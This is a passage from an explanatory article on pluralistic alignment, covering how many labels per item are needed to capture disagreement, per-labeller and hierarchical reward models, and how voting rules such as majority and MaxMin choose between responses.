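| Labels per item | Matching the vote shares | Recognising which items divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
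| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Label smoothing, at the levels Kohli tried, did little or nothing to help the model recognise divisive items. He expects the general pattern to hold elsewhere but not the exact numbers, which come from a small model on one task.

A single reward score can reproduce a 75% vote for a response, but it can't show whether the same 25% of people disagree on every similar pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward functions, with the goal that the share of functions preferring a response matches the share of people who do. The method needs at least two labels per pair, but not the labellers' identities. One of the paper's datasets had a single label for most comparisons, so the researchers could use only a small part of it.

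A developer can give each labeller a personal adjustment to a shared score, or fit a separate score for each group. In the bluntness example, either approach would predict both preferences correctly without treating anyone as unreliable. Separate scores are a problem for small groups because they have less data. A group that supplies 5% of 40,000 labels has only 2,000 for its own model.

Hierarchical models reduce this problem by using data from other labellers when someone's record is short. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses one to combine clinicians' comparisons of answers to mental-health questions. The model smooths the labels while preserving differences between clinicians that could decide a close question. But a model that relies too heavily on other labellers' data pulls its estimates for unusual labellers towards the average.

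Models of individual labellers also tend to work worst for the people majority voting overlooks. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that prediction errors were larger for labellers who disagreed more with others. On a 100-point scale, each extra standard deviation of disagreement added about 250 to the mean squared error, which would turn a typical miss of 20 points into one of about 25. Grouping people by demographic traits may not help much, since these traits explained little of the variation in PluriHarms' harm ratings.

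**Voting rules.** Any method that chooses one response contains a voting rule, whether or not the developer has stated it. Suppose 70% of users belong to one group and 30% to another, and they rate three responses out of 10:

| Response | Larger group | Smaller group | Average over users | Lower group rating | Users who rate it 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 1 | 70% |
| B | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 2 | 30% |
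| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 100% |

Response A wins a majority vote for the favourite and has the highest average rating. Response C wins under a rule that maximises the less satisfied group's rating, or one that counts how many people find each response acceptable. MaxMin-RLHF, one of the group-aware methods that Chua and colleagues cite, is named after the idea of raising the lowest reward.

Protecting the least satisfied group gives a small group a lot of power, and the result depends on how the developer defines the groups. It also requires ratings that are comparable across groups. Scores from separate Bradley–Terry models aren't comparable, because they have no common zero and a group that answers less consistently will appear to have weaker preferences. Counting acceptable responses avoids comparing the strength of preferences, but labellers must judge each response separately, as Chua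 and colleagues' participants did. The developer can't recover those judgements from forced choices later, and so has to consider the voting rule when choosing the rating form.
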